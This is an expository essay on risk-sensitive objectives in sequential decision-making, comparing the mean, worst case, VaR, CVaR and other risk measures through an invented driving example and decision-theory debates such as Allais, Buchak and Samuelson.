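# Risk-sensitive objectives and the left tail of outcomes in sequential decision-making

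## Sequential decisions, average return and the left tail

In sequential decision-making, an agent acts step by step, and each action affects both the immediate result and the situations that follow. Driving, medical treatment and the control of a stormwater network all have this form. Because chance enters at every step, one way of acting produces a distribution of total results, and comparing two ways of acting requires reducing each distribution to a single score. The usual score is the average. Risk-sensitive objectives use a different score, and those designed with grave failures in mind give extra weight to the left tail, the bad end of the distribution. This generally lowers average performance.

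### The model

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At time step $t$, the agent observes a state $S_t$ and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and enters a new state $S_{t+1}$. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include any information about the past that affects them.

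The chapter's running example is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but a search on a low battery may drain it completely. Someone then has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state, for instance one car trip, and the return is the total reward collected on the way:

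$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T.$$

Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Higher returns are better throughout.

Under a fixed policy, the return $G$ is a random variable. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) describe the return from a given state and action as having the same distribution as the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state and action. The spread therefore comes from the reward, the move to the next state and action, and the return that follows. A robot that always searches when its battery is low will have many good days and a few on which it has to be rescued.

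### Four ways to score a distribution of returns

**The mean**, $\mathbb{E}[G]$, is the default objective, and judging a policy by it alone is called risk-neutral. The textbook chapter proposes, as its "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising expected total reward. Bellemare (2023), in the lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, quotes Richard Bellman, the founder of the field, who wrote in 1957 that people agreed fairly unanimously on using "some average of the possible outcomes". The mean does not show how widely outcomes vary, as a toy problem that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos built for another purpose illustrates. One action yields 0 for certain, and the other yields $1+\epsilon$ or $-1+\epsilon$ with equal probability. For any positive $\epsilon$, however small, the gamble has the higher mean, so a risk-neutral agent chooses it.

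The worst case, at the other extreme, is the largest number that the return has zero probability of falling below. In their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) credit worst-case design with great success in aerospace. They also say that it needs disturbances with known limits that do not shift unexpectedly, and that the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use.

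Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) lie between the two. Both take a risk level α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the objective looks at. VaR is the threshold below which that fraction falls:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(G) = \inf\{x : P(G \le x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

CVaR is the average return over the worst α fraction, and it has two equivalent forms:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(G)\,du = \max_{s}\left\{ s - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(s-G,\,0)] \right\}.$$

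The second form looks roundabout but is the more useful one for computation. It picks a threshold $s$ and then subtracts the average shortfall below it, magnified by $1/\alpha$. The best $s$ turns out to be the VaR. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst case, so a single dial runs between the two extremes. (Other risk measures exist, some of them built on the variance.)

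Conventions differ enough between papers to cause real mistakes. Wang and Chapman work with costs, where the bad tail is on the right, and let α be the worst fraction. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, also work with costs but let α be a confidence level, so that their 0.95 corresponds to 0.05 in the formulas above. (Their text then describes CVaR as the average of the worst α fraction of losses, although their formula averages over the worst 1 − α.)

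### An invented example: following distance

Suppose a driver on a motorway can follow the car in front closely or keep a wide gap. Following closely has a 0.99 probability of returning 10 and a 0.01 probability of a crash, which returns −500. Keeping a wide gap always returns 4.

| Score | Close following | Wide gap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.9 | 4 | close following |
| Worst case | −500 | 4 | wide gap |
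| VaR at α = 0.05 | 10 | 4 | close following |
| CVaR at α = 0.05 | −92 | 4 | wide gap |

The 1% chance of a crash, which is 510 worse than an ordinary trip, lowers the mean by 5.1, from 10 to 4.9, which is still more than 4. The crash doesn't affect VaR at the 5% level, because crashes make up only the worst 1% of trips and the fifth-percentile trip is an ordinary one. CVaR averages over the whole worst 5% of trips, of which one fifth are crashes and four fifths are ordinary: 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 10 = −92.

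Suppose the crash were a hundred times worse, at −50,000. VaR would stay at 10, while CVaR would drop to −9,992 and the mean to −490.1. An agent maximizing the mean would now choose the wide gap. Chow and colleagues note that VaR does not measure the costs beyond its threshold, but they consider it useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. In that case, limiting VaR limits the probability of failure. Wang and Chapman reply, in effect, that severity matters as well as probability when some failures will happen anyway and their severity can still vary.

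CVaR is often defined as the expected return given that the return is at or below the VaR. Wang and Chapman state that this shortcut works when the distribution has no jump at the VaR. The driving example has such a jump. Its VaR is 10 and every trip returns 10 or less, so the shortcut averages over all trips and gives the mean, 4.9, instead of the correct CVaR, −92.

How cautious CVaR is depends on α. For any α of at least 0.01, close following has a CVaR of $10 - 5.1/\alpha$, which is −0.2 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 0.85. Maximizing CVaR selects the wide gap when α is below 0.85 and close following when it is above. Even a mild aversion to risk therefore changes the choice in this example, but only because crashes are so common in it. With a crash probability $p$ (and α no smaller than $p$), the switch comes at $\alpha = 85p$. If one trip in a million ended in a crash of the same size, the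 switch would come at 0.000085, and maximizing CVaR at the 5% level would select close following, just as maximizing the mean does. An objective that averages the worst 5% of outcomes gives little protection against a failure that makes up a tiny fraction of that 5%.

### Why it matters that decisions come in sequence

A single bet also has a distribution of results, but a sequence of decisions adds mechanisms that can lengthen the left tail and gives the agent more ways to respond to it.

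Small errors can compound over a sequence of decisions. *Sequence of Expert* (2025), a paper on driving software that learns by imitating human drivers, explains that each action changes the next state, so small deviations carry the car into situations absent from its training data, where it makes larger errors, until it collides or leaves the road. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study a learner that sees only recordings of an expert and has to choose continuous quantities, such as a steering angle. They prove that, even where the physical system damps disturbances by itself, there are problems on which any smooth, deterministic imitator's error in execution exceeds its training error by a factor exponential in the number of steps. In discrete problems the growth is at most polynomial. Committing to several actions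 at once helps, and so do more varied demonstrations. The result concerns expected error, so it does not directly measure a tail, but it shows that a policy that makes only small errors at each step can still fail badly over an episode.

Some states, such as a fatal crash, cannot be left, and modellers call them absorbing. If the invented driver now makes 100 trips and, as a first assumption, a crash on one trip doesn't affect later trips, close following averages 490 in total against 400 for the wide gap. Close following therefore still has the higher mean, although the chance of at least one crash has risen to 63%. VaR at the 5% level now reflects the danger: it is −530, because three or more crashes happen in about 8% of such runs. Whether VaR reflects the risk of a crash thus depends on whether the modeller treats one trip or a hundred as the episode.

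If the first crash instead ends the driving for good, the average total for close following falls to about 311, against 400 for the wide gap, so maximizing the mean now favors the wide gap. With these numbers, the reversal happens once the horizon reaches 43 trips. Maximizing the average therefore justifies some of the caution without a special objective, provided the horizon is long enough and the average accounts for the future lost in a crash. Tail objectives are left to justify any caution beyond that, though it is disputed whether a suitable utility function could do so too.

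A sequence also lets an agent vary its caution over time, keeping a wide gap in the rain and a shorter one on a dry, empty road. If the objective is the CVaR of the whole episode, the right amount of caution depends on what has happened so far. In the second CVaR formula, with the threshold $s$ fixed, only a shortfall below $s$ lowers the objective. If $s$ is 0, an agent that has already collected 40 can lose 20 on a gamble and stay above the threshold, while an agent that has collected 5 would end at −15, even though both may be in the same physical state. Chow and colleagues therefore add the running total of costs to the state. For a broader family of tail objectives, *Beyond CVaR* (2025) credits earlier work by Bäuerle, Rieder and Glauner with showing that it is enough to add the reward gathered so far and the current discount factor. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman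 Operator on L-infinity* (2026) cites several proofs that policies based only on the original state can fall short of the best achievable CVaR.

### Chance and ignorance

In the example, the crash probability was known. In practice someone has to estimate it, and a small error can change which policy has the higher average return. Close following has the higher average at a crash probability of 1%, but the lower one above about 1.18%. A modest record of past trips would not settle which side of that threshold the true rate is on, because at a true rate of 1%, 100 trips with close following have a 37% chance of including no crash.

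Uncertainty can come from chance or from ignorance. Chance (aleatoric uncertainty) is the variation that remains when all the probabilities are known. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is not knowing the probabilities, and more data can reduce it. The distribution of returns covers only chance. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it describes the randomness of the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about that environment. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents ignorance with a separate distribution over the average return, which varies because the true dynamics are unknown.

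An objective can be averse to uncertainty about the transition probabilities or to chance under fixed probabilities. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) treat the transition probabilities as random. They average the return over episodes for each possible set of probabilities, then apply a risk measure across the sets. When the risk measure is the worst case, this gives the robust MDP, in which the agent prepares for the least favourable plausible probabilities but still averages over chance under them.

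Suppose, in the invented example, that the crash probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Close following then averages 7.45 in the safer world and 2.35 in the more dangerous one. Its CVaR at the 5% level is 2.35 when applied to ignorance alone and −92, as before, when applied to chance. Both scores favour the wide gap. If the driver then learns that the true probability is exactly 1%, the ignorance-averse score rises to 4.9 and the choice switches to close following, but the chance-averse score stays at −92 and still favours the wide gap. An engineer who says that a car should be careful until more is known about the risk is therefore describing aversion to ignorance, while someone who thinks that a known 1% chance of a crash is too high for any ordinary benefit is describing aversion to chance.

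Ignorance also has a different effect over time, because a mistaken probability is wrong at every step. Benyamine and colleagues give the example of a two-state process that pays 1 per step until it falls into an absorbing state that pays nothing. The probability of surviving a step is unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected total is about 2.56 if the probability is drawn once and kept, but 1.82 if it is redrawn at every step. The totals differ because a single draw affects every step in the same direction, while fresh draws tend to cancel out.

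### What different kinds of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether agents should weigh the left tail more heavily. One is mathematical argument, which establishes what an objective implies, including which policies are best under it and whether an algorithm can find them. It doesn't establish how often the assumptions hold in the real world.

Simulation can run the same situation thousands of times, enough to collect data on rare bad outcomes and to measure how much caution lowers the average return. However, it includes only the accidents that the simulator's designers made possible. The type of test also matters. *Sequence of Expert* reports that the planners that best match recorded human driving are often not the ones that drive best when their own actions determine what happens next.

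Experiments can show how much weight people give to rare disasters and whether they do so consistently. Showing that a machine should give them the same weight also requires an ethical argument.

Records of driverless cars on public roads show real outcomes, but they do not directly show which objective the software pursued, and differences in roads, speeds and weather can be mistaken for differences in caution. The harder problem is that crashes are rare. After $n$ independent trips without a crash, the 95% upper limit on the crash probability is roughly $3/n$, so a claim of less than one crash per million trips requires about three million crash-free trips.

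## Arguments for weighting the worst outcomes, and the expected-utility reply

The simplest argument for weighting the left tail is that losses from grave failures don't average out over later episodes. People often defend the average as roughly what the agent collects per episode in the long run, but a driver who dies on a trip makes no further trips to offset the loss. In the invented driving example, close following averages 4.9 per trip, but each trip returns either 10 or −500.

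This argument removes one justification for the mean, but it doesn't justify CVaR, since no trip returns −92 either. It also doesn't affect justifications that don't rely on the long run, such as the one from expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk.

### Ruin

The case is stronger for gambles that multiply wealth, because their average outcome is misleading even in the long run. Suppose a bettor stakes everything each round on a fair coin that raises their wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The average factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But over a long series, heads and tails come up about equally often, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.95.

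For a bettor who starts with $100, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while median wealth is about 52 cents. The bettor has a 14% chance of finishing ahead. More than half of the average comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which together have a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

Collins, in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics*, says that most individuals who take such a bet lose, and that in the long run everyone does. He adds that economists can readily explain refusing the bet as risk aversion. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, for instance, each round lowers expected utility by about 0.053, so the bettor declines at any level of wealth. A bettor with the same utility who can stake part of their wealth does best to stake a quarter of it each round, and their wealth then typically grows by 0.6% a round. This is the Kelly rule for maximizing growth, which,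 as the investment firm Elm Wealth (2016) points out, implicitly assumes logarithmic utility.

The argument from growth therefore supports a particular utility function rather than CVaR in particular. An agent that maximizes the 5% CVaR of a single round also declines the quarter stake, because the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of 10%. The argument also applies poorly to driving, where returns add instead of multiplying. Ruin in driving usually means a crash that ends the sequence, and with the earlier numbers, maximizing the average was enough to select the wide gap once the horizon reached 43 trips.

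### Underpriced harms

Designers may also set the penalty for a rare harm too low. They have to choose a number for an event they have hardly ever observed, and the average is sensitive to that number. In the driving example, maximizing the mean selects the wide gap once the penalty for a crash exceeds 590. A designer who sets it at 500 when the right figure is 600 gets the wrong policy.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger in an autonomous car would be happy to hear that its average behavior is not to crash. The passenger presumably would not be, but the question conflates typical behavior with expected return. A car that crashes on 1% of trips does not crash on a typical trip, but its expected return includes the crashes, weighted by whatever penalty the designer has assigned them. The passenger has reason to object to the expected return only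 if that penalty is too low, or if a correct penalty still leaves out something about risk.

CVaR does give some protection against a price that is too low. If a crash has probability $p$ (no larger than α) and costs $c$, then close following has

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = 10 - \frac{p}{\alpha}(10 + c).$$

This equals the mean for the same trip when the crash loss, measured relative to an ordinary trip, is multiplied by $1/\alpha$. At the 5% level the multiplier is 20, and maximizing CVaR selects the wide gap for any crash penalty above 20. Maximizing CVaR also protects against a wrong model, such as one that underestimates the crash probability. With a crash penalty of 500, it selects the wide gap whenever the crash probability is above 0.059%, compared with 1.18% for the mean. However, it does not protect against a harm that the designer has left out of the reward.

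Given the formula, an easy alternative is to multiply the crash loss by 20 and keep maximizing the mean. Majumdar and Pavone warn that shaping costs this way "can quickly turn into an exercise in 'cost function hacking'" and can make a robot behave irrationally unless the designer is careful. They prefer to state costs in money. They imagine a certification agency that demands a deposit large enough to cover what a robot might cost. The agency's attitude to risk determines the size of the deposit.

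Keeping the two apart is practical because other people can check a repair bill more easily than a penalty that mixes the bill with someone's fear of it. But Majumdar and Pavone give no example of a shaped cost that goes wrong, and in the driving example choosing α = 0.05 and multiplying the crash loss by 20 are the same decision, which someone has to justify either way. Majumdar and Pavone are equally critical of the opposite extreme, since a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

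### The expected-utility reply

Defenders of expected utility theory say that no special objective is necessary, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already allows for risk aversion. The theory derives an agent's utilities from the agent's choices between lotteries. The worst outcome can be given a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome in between is then the probability $q$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $q$ and the worst otherwise.

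The textbook chapter *Risk* lists five axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity, independence and reduction. An agent whose preferences satisfy them always chooses as if maximizing expected utility. None of the axioms requires a choice to be repeated, so the theory applies even to a choice made only once, and the single-run argument against it fails.

In expected-utility theory, a risk-averse agent has a concave utility function, so each further unit of money or return adds less utility than the one before. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, give the example of insuring a $10,000 car. The owner's expected cost is $237.50 without insurance and $272 with a $2,000-deductible policy, including the premium and any losses the owner still has to pay. A risk-neutral owner therefore does not insure, but an owner with the exponential utility function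 in their example buys the policy. They object to such functions on practical grounds, because they are hard to interpret, hard to elicit from people, and complicate optimization. They consider risk measures like CVaR easier to elicit.

Utility can also be interpreted in two ways. It may summarize an agent's preferences, in which case a concave function only describes a risk-averse agent, or it may measure how good outcomes are. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that designers of artificial agents assume the second interpretation. They specify how well each outcome meets the agent's goals and have the agent maximize the expected value of that measure, which rules out aversion to risk in goal achievement itself.

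Thoma illustrates the problem with a rescue center that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If all lives count equally, the value of a rescue is proportional to the number saved, and the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.5 against 1. She thinks that many people would still choose the certain rescue, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. Expected utility theory can accommodate their choice on the first interpretation, with a utility function that is concave in lives saved. That function, however, no longer measures the value of the lives. So the reply works formally, but an engineer who treats reward as a measure of value and maximizes its average has not applied it.

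### Allais's choices and weighting by rank

A harder problem for the theory is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, for which no utility function works. A review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book on the subject, *Risk and Rationality*, presents them with three prizes:

| Chance | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | OK | OK | Bad | Bad |
| 10% | OK | Good | OK | Good |
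| 1% | OK | Bad | OK | Bad |

A reasonable person might prefer L1 to L2, because L1 is safe, and L4 to L3, because 10% is nearly as good as 11% and the prize is better. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, reports that most people do choose this way. But under expected utility, preferring L1 to L2 requires

$$0.11\,u(\text{OK}) > 0.10\,u(\text{Good}) + 0.01\,u(\text{Bad}),$$

and preferring L4 to L3 requires the reverse inequality.

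The conflict comes from the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion should not change which of the two an agent prefers. L1 and L2 have the same prize in the 89% row, and so do L3 and L4. The two pairs differ only in that shared prize, which therefore should not affect the choice.

Buchak defends the common choices as rational and drops the axiom. Her risk-weighted expected utility ranks the outcomes from worst to best, $u_1 \le u_2 \le \dots \le u_n$, and weights each improvement by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, gives the formula:

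$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} (u_j - u_{j-1})\, r\big(P(U \ge u_j)\big).$$

A cautious agent has a convex $r$, such as $r(p) = p^2$, which gives little weight to unlikely improvements. With Bad worth 0, OK worth 1 and Good worth 2, L1 scores 1, L2 scores 0.9901, L3 scores 0.0121 and L4 scores 0.02, which reproduces the common choices of L1 over L2 and L4 over L3. *What is risk aversion* places Buchak's theory in a family with rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, which also use a risk function. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that $r(p) = p$ gives expected utility, so her theory permits everything expected utility permits and much more.

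Buchak's formula becomes CVaR when utility equals return and $r(p) = \max\{0,\ 1 - (1-p)/\alpha\}$. For close following at the 5% level, $r(0.99) = 0.8$, and the formula gives −500 + 0.8 × 510 = −92, as before. Arguments for weighting outcomes by rank therefore partly support CVaR.

But CVaR does not reproduce Allais's choices. At the 5% level, L1 beats L2, but L3 and L4 tie because the worst 5% of outcomes are Bad in both. No other α produces both strict preferences, whatever Good is worth. With the values above, an equal mixture of the mean and the 5% CVaR does reproduce Allais's choices. If those choices are why we depart from expected utility, they are a reason to use an objective that gives extra weight to the tail but still counts the other outcomes.

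The objections to Buchak mostly concern independence. *Risk* describes an influential argument that agents who violate the axioms are disposed to make patently bad choices in multi-stage problems, where they can change their minds partway through a plan. Other critics reject the evidence, holding either that the common choices are mistaken or that getting Bad after turning down a certain OK is worse than getting Bad alone, so L2 and L4 do not really share a prize. Ahmed remarks that the gap between theory and practice may be "neither here nor there" when the question is how people ought to choose.

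In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue that Buchak's theory has trouble accounting for the common Allais choices even on its own terms. They hold that the theory applies only when outcomes are complete descriptions of everything the agent cares about. A prize is not an outcome in that sense, because its value depends on the rest of the agent's life, which is uncertain. The trouble arises once that uncertainty is included. Thoma and Weisberg also find technical and philosophical problems with both answers that Buchak (2017) gave to an earlier version of the objection in *Replies to Commentators*. Allais's choices show that weighting by rank is a coherent alternative to expected utility, but they don't settle whether it is the better theory.

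### Repetition

Even a coherent alternative to expected utility might make no difference in practice. Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, argues that rational agents evaluate extended courses of action rather than single choices, and that over a long series of choices Buchak's theory recommends roughly what expected utility does. Wilkinson objects that the series may have to be extremely long for the two to agree.

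Wilkinson's example compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. If utility is the square root of the number cured, repeating the gamble becomes better than repeating the certain cure only after about 2,540 repetitions. Under Buchak's formula with $r(p) = p^2$, it takes about 320,000. (Wilkinson gives this figure as 11, but after 11 repetitions the formula scores the gamble at about 1.1 and the certain cures at 11.) The figures differ because, over $n$ repetitions, the penalty for spread per repetition shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under a smooth utility function, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ under rank weighting. Wilkinson adds that some decisions, such as Truman's about the atomic bomb, have stakes too high for any realistic number of later choices to outweigh, but that few people ever face such a decision.

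In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson questioned whether repeating a gamble should reassure anyone. He had offered colleagues a coin toss that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined, saying he would feel the loss more than the gain, but offered to take 100 such tosses. The average gain from 100 tosses is $5,000, and the chance of losing money is about 0.04%.

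Samuelson called this a fallacy. He proved that if an expected-utility maximizer would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could reach, it must also refuse the series. Whatever the outcome of the first 99 tosses, the agent would rather skip the last one, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none.

The theorem applies to the driving example. An agent with exponential utility, $u(G) = -e^{-G/1000}$, is indifferent between one close-following trip and a certain return of 3.37, so it keeps the wide gap, which returns 4. Its aversion to risk doesn't depend on what it has already gained, so it values a million independent close-following trips at 3.37 million, against 4 million for the wide gap, and it makes the same choice for any number of trips.

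Ross (1999) reports that Benartzi and Thaler count Samuelson's result against expected utility theory, because they find it implausible that anyone would turn down the 100 tosses. Samuelson also limits the theorem in a footnote, noting that a series may be acceptable if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher levels of wealth.

The scope of that exception is disputed. Wilkinson states a theorem that, under any utility function that makes an agent steadily less reluctant to take a fixed bet as wealth rises, the agent will always prefer the option with the higher average if the choice is repeated enough times. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that more repetitions can make the offer less attractive to such agents. With one standard utility function, an agent needs wealth of at least $401 to accept a single Samuelson bet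 and at least $1,103 to accept 11.

Whelan is right that falling risk aversion does not guarantee that an agent will accept a long enough series of bets. Under $u(x) = x - e^{-x/100}$, where $x$ is the number of dollars won, risk aversion falls steadily with wealth, yet the agent accepts up to 19 of Samuelson's bets and refuses any larger number. Long losing runs become less likely as the series grows, but their disutility grows faster than their probability falls.

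Samuelson thought his colleague had confused adding risks with dividing them. An insurance company that doubles the number of ships it insures also doubles its largest possible loss. Sharing the same ships among more owners lowers the risk to each, so his colleague should have asked for 100 tosses at $2 against $1.

### Whose tail counts

An agent that maximizes CVaR is not an expected-utility maximizer, so Samuelson's theorem does not bind it, and for such an agent the number of trips matters a great deal. If $n$ trips are independent, the total return from close following averages $4.9n$, with a standard deviation of about $50.7\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$, its CVaR at the 5% level is approximately

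$$4.9\,n - 105\sqrt{n}.$$

For a million trips this gives about 4.8 million, compared with 4 million for the wide gap. Maximizing the CVaR of the fleet's total therefore selects close following, even though maximizing the CVaR of a single trip selects the wide gap. The choice switches from the wide gap to close following at roughly 14,000 trips.

A steady fleet total does not make passengers safer. The total is steady because the number of crashes is steady, at about 10,000 per million trips. The operator can plan for them almost exactly, but each passenger still faces a 1% chance of a crash on each trip. An objective based on the tail of the total gives no protection against harms that are nearly certain to occur somewhere in the fleet, so only the penalty assigned to each crash discourages them.

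Thoma's chapter on artificial agents shows that it can matter on whose behalf a machine decides, even when only deaths are counted. In her example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. She thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. But if a designer settles 100,000 independent cases at once, the expected number of deaths is 300 for staying in lane and 200 for changing lanes, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 people is only about 0.7%.

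CVaR at the 5% level does not produce the drivers' caution here. All of the deaths fall within the worst 5% of cases under either choice, so CVaR ranks the two options the same way the mean does and favors changing lanes. An agent maximizing the CVaR of a single case stays in lane only if α is below 0.2%.

Thoma sees drawbacks on both sides. Reasonable people differ in how much risk they accept, and users may feel responsible for what their cars do, which are reasons to let users adjust the setting. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and following users' caution would mean accepting a policy that almost certainly kills more people. Her own example weakens the case for user settings in driving, because the passenger is safe either way and a personal setting would distribute danger among other people.

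The fleet calculation and Thoma's 100,000 cases both assume that trips are independent. They may not be if the whole fleet runs the same software. Suppose the 1% chance of a crash is instead a 1% chance of a single fault that makes every trip crash. The total still averages 4.9 million, but its CVaR at the 5% level is −92 million, so maximizing CVaR selects the wide gap again.

A much smaller shared risk has the same effect. If crashes are independent as before, but there is also a chance of about 1 in 13,000 that a fault crashes the whole fleet, the CVaR of the total falls to 4 million, the same as with the wide gap. The average falls only to about 4.86 million. Maximizing the mean still selects close following until the chance of the shared fault reaches about 1 in 560.

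## Risk measures and the axioms used to judge them

The arguments for weighting the worst outcomes apply to several risk measures besides CVaR, and these measures can rank the same two policies differently. One way to narrow the choice is to list the properties that any sensible risk measure should have, called axioms, and check which measures satisfy them.

This approach began in finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, examined existing rules for measuring financial risk, including those of American securities regulators, and proposed four axioms. They called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. Majumdar and Pavone apply these axioms to robots and add two more. As a sign of the theory's influence in finance, they cite the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which in 2014 changed its market risk guidelines from VaR, which is not coherent,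 to CVaR, which is.

### Six axioms and a deposit

Majumdar and Pavone interpret each axiom as a requirement on their imagined certification agency, which holds a deposit against what a robot may cost. Let $\rho(G)$ be the score that a risk measure gives to the return $G$, with higher scores better. The deposit is then $-\rho(G)$, so a car that follows closely, with a 5% CVaR of −92, needs a deposit of 92. The four coherence axioms are:

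- Monotonicity: if $G \ge H$ in every outcome, then $\rho(G) \ge \rho(H)$. A car that does better than another in both sun and rain should not need a larger deposit.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(G + c) = \rho(G) + c$ for any constant $c$. A certain extra charge of 50 raises the deposit by 50.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda G) = \lambda\,\rho(G)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$. Doubling every gain and loss doubles the deposit.
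- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits. For scores the inequality reverses, $\rho(G + H) \ge \rho(G) + \rho(H)$.

Majumdar and Pavone add:

- Comonotone additivity: if $G$ and $H$ never move in opposite directions from one outcome to another, then $\rho(G + H) = \rho(G) + \rho(H)$. Two robots that do badly in the same circumstances earn no discount.
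- Law invariance: returns with the same distribution get the same score, whichever events produce the losses.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, so the axioms don't determine how cautious an agent should be, but they do rule out some popular measures.

### Penalties for spread

The oldest alternative subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[G] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(G), \qquad \beta > 0.$$

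Panda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, trace the variance penalty to Markowitz's portfolio theory and, for MDPs, to work by Sobel and White. They still favor it for manufacturing because it has a single parameter and corresponds to what engineers call process variability. In their case study on making superconductors, one version of their method reduced the standard deviation of episode returns by 63%.

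A penalty on variance makes sense when deviations in both directions are harmful, but it also penalizes outcomes above the mean. Compare a sure 0 with an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble cannot do worse than the sure 0, so monotonicity requires that it score at least as high. But its mean is 5 and its variance is 25, so with β = ½ it scores 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, and the agent prefers the sure 0.

Majumdar and Pavone give an example in which every outcome is a loss. One controller returns −1, −2, −3 or −4 with equal probability. Another returns −2, −2, −3 or −4 in the same four cases, so it is never better and sometimes worse. If each is scored by its mean minus β times its variance, with β = 1, the better controller gets −3.75 and the worse one −3.44, because worsening the best outcome reduces the variance. Majumdar and Pavone list law invariance as the only axiom this measure satisfies, but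 it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant doesn't change the variance.

Using the standard deviation instead puts the penalty in the same units as the return. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, finds this appealing as a way of setting safety margins, but says that it has a major flaw, the lack of coherence. With a margin of two standard deviations, the gamble on 0 or 10 scores 5 − 10 = −5, again below the sure 0. A better repair is to penalize only shortfalls below the mean $\mu$:

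$$\mu - c\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu - G,\,0)^2\big]}, \qquad 0 \le c \le 1.$$

The mean-semideviation measure subtracts $c$ times the semideviation from the mean. With $c = 1$, the gamble scores 1.46, and the measure satisfies every axiom except comonotone additivity.

### Exponential utility

The entropic risk measure is the certain return that an agent with exponential utility would accept in place of the gamble:

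$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\theta G}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

Howard and Matheson pioneered the use of the entropic risk measure in MDPs. For small θ, it is close to the mean minus θ/2 times the variance, but unlike that mean-variance score, it is monotone. With θ = 1, the gamble on 0 or 10 scores 0.69 under the entropic measure and −7.5 under the mean-variance score. With θ = 0.001, the entropic measure of the close-following trip is 3.37, the value that an agent with exponential utility gave it in the discussion of Samuelson's theorem.

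The entropic measure is very sensitive to how severe a loss is. If the crash in the driving example returned −50,000, close following would score about −45,400 with θ = 0.001, compared with −9,992 under the 5% CVaR. Panda and colleagues object that, in practice, this family's parameter has no direct interpretation in terms of variance, and that values can grow exponentially with the parameter, which causes numerical difficulties.

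The measure also violates positive homogeneity. If every return from close following doubles, the score falls from 3.37 to 2.42 instead of rising to 6.74. Majumdar and Pavone justify the axiom by saying that scaling all costs merely changes the units. But a change of units also changes θ, so someone who switches from dollars to cents would divide θ by 100 and make the same choices as before. The axiom rules out treating a loss of 1,000 as more than twice as bad as a loss of 500, which an owner who can survive only the smaller loss has good reason to do.

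Financial mathematicians can replace positive homogeneity and subadditivity with a weaker requirement called convexity, under which the risk of a weighted average of two positions is no greater than the same weighted average of their risks. Convexity keeps the preference for diversification without requiring risk to be proportional to the size of a position. The entropic risk measure satisfies it.

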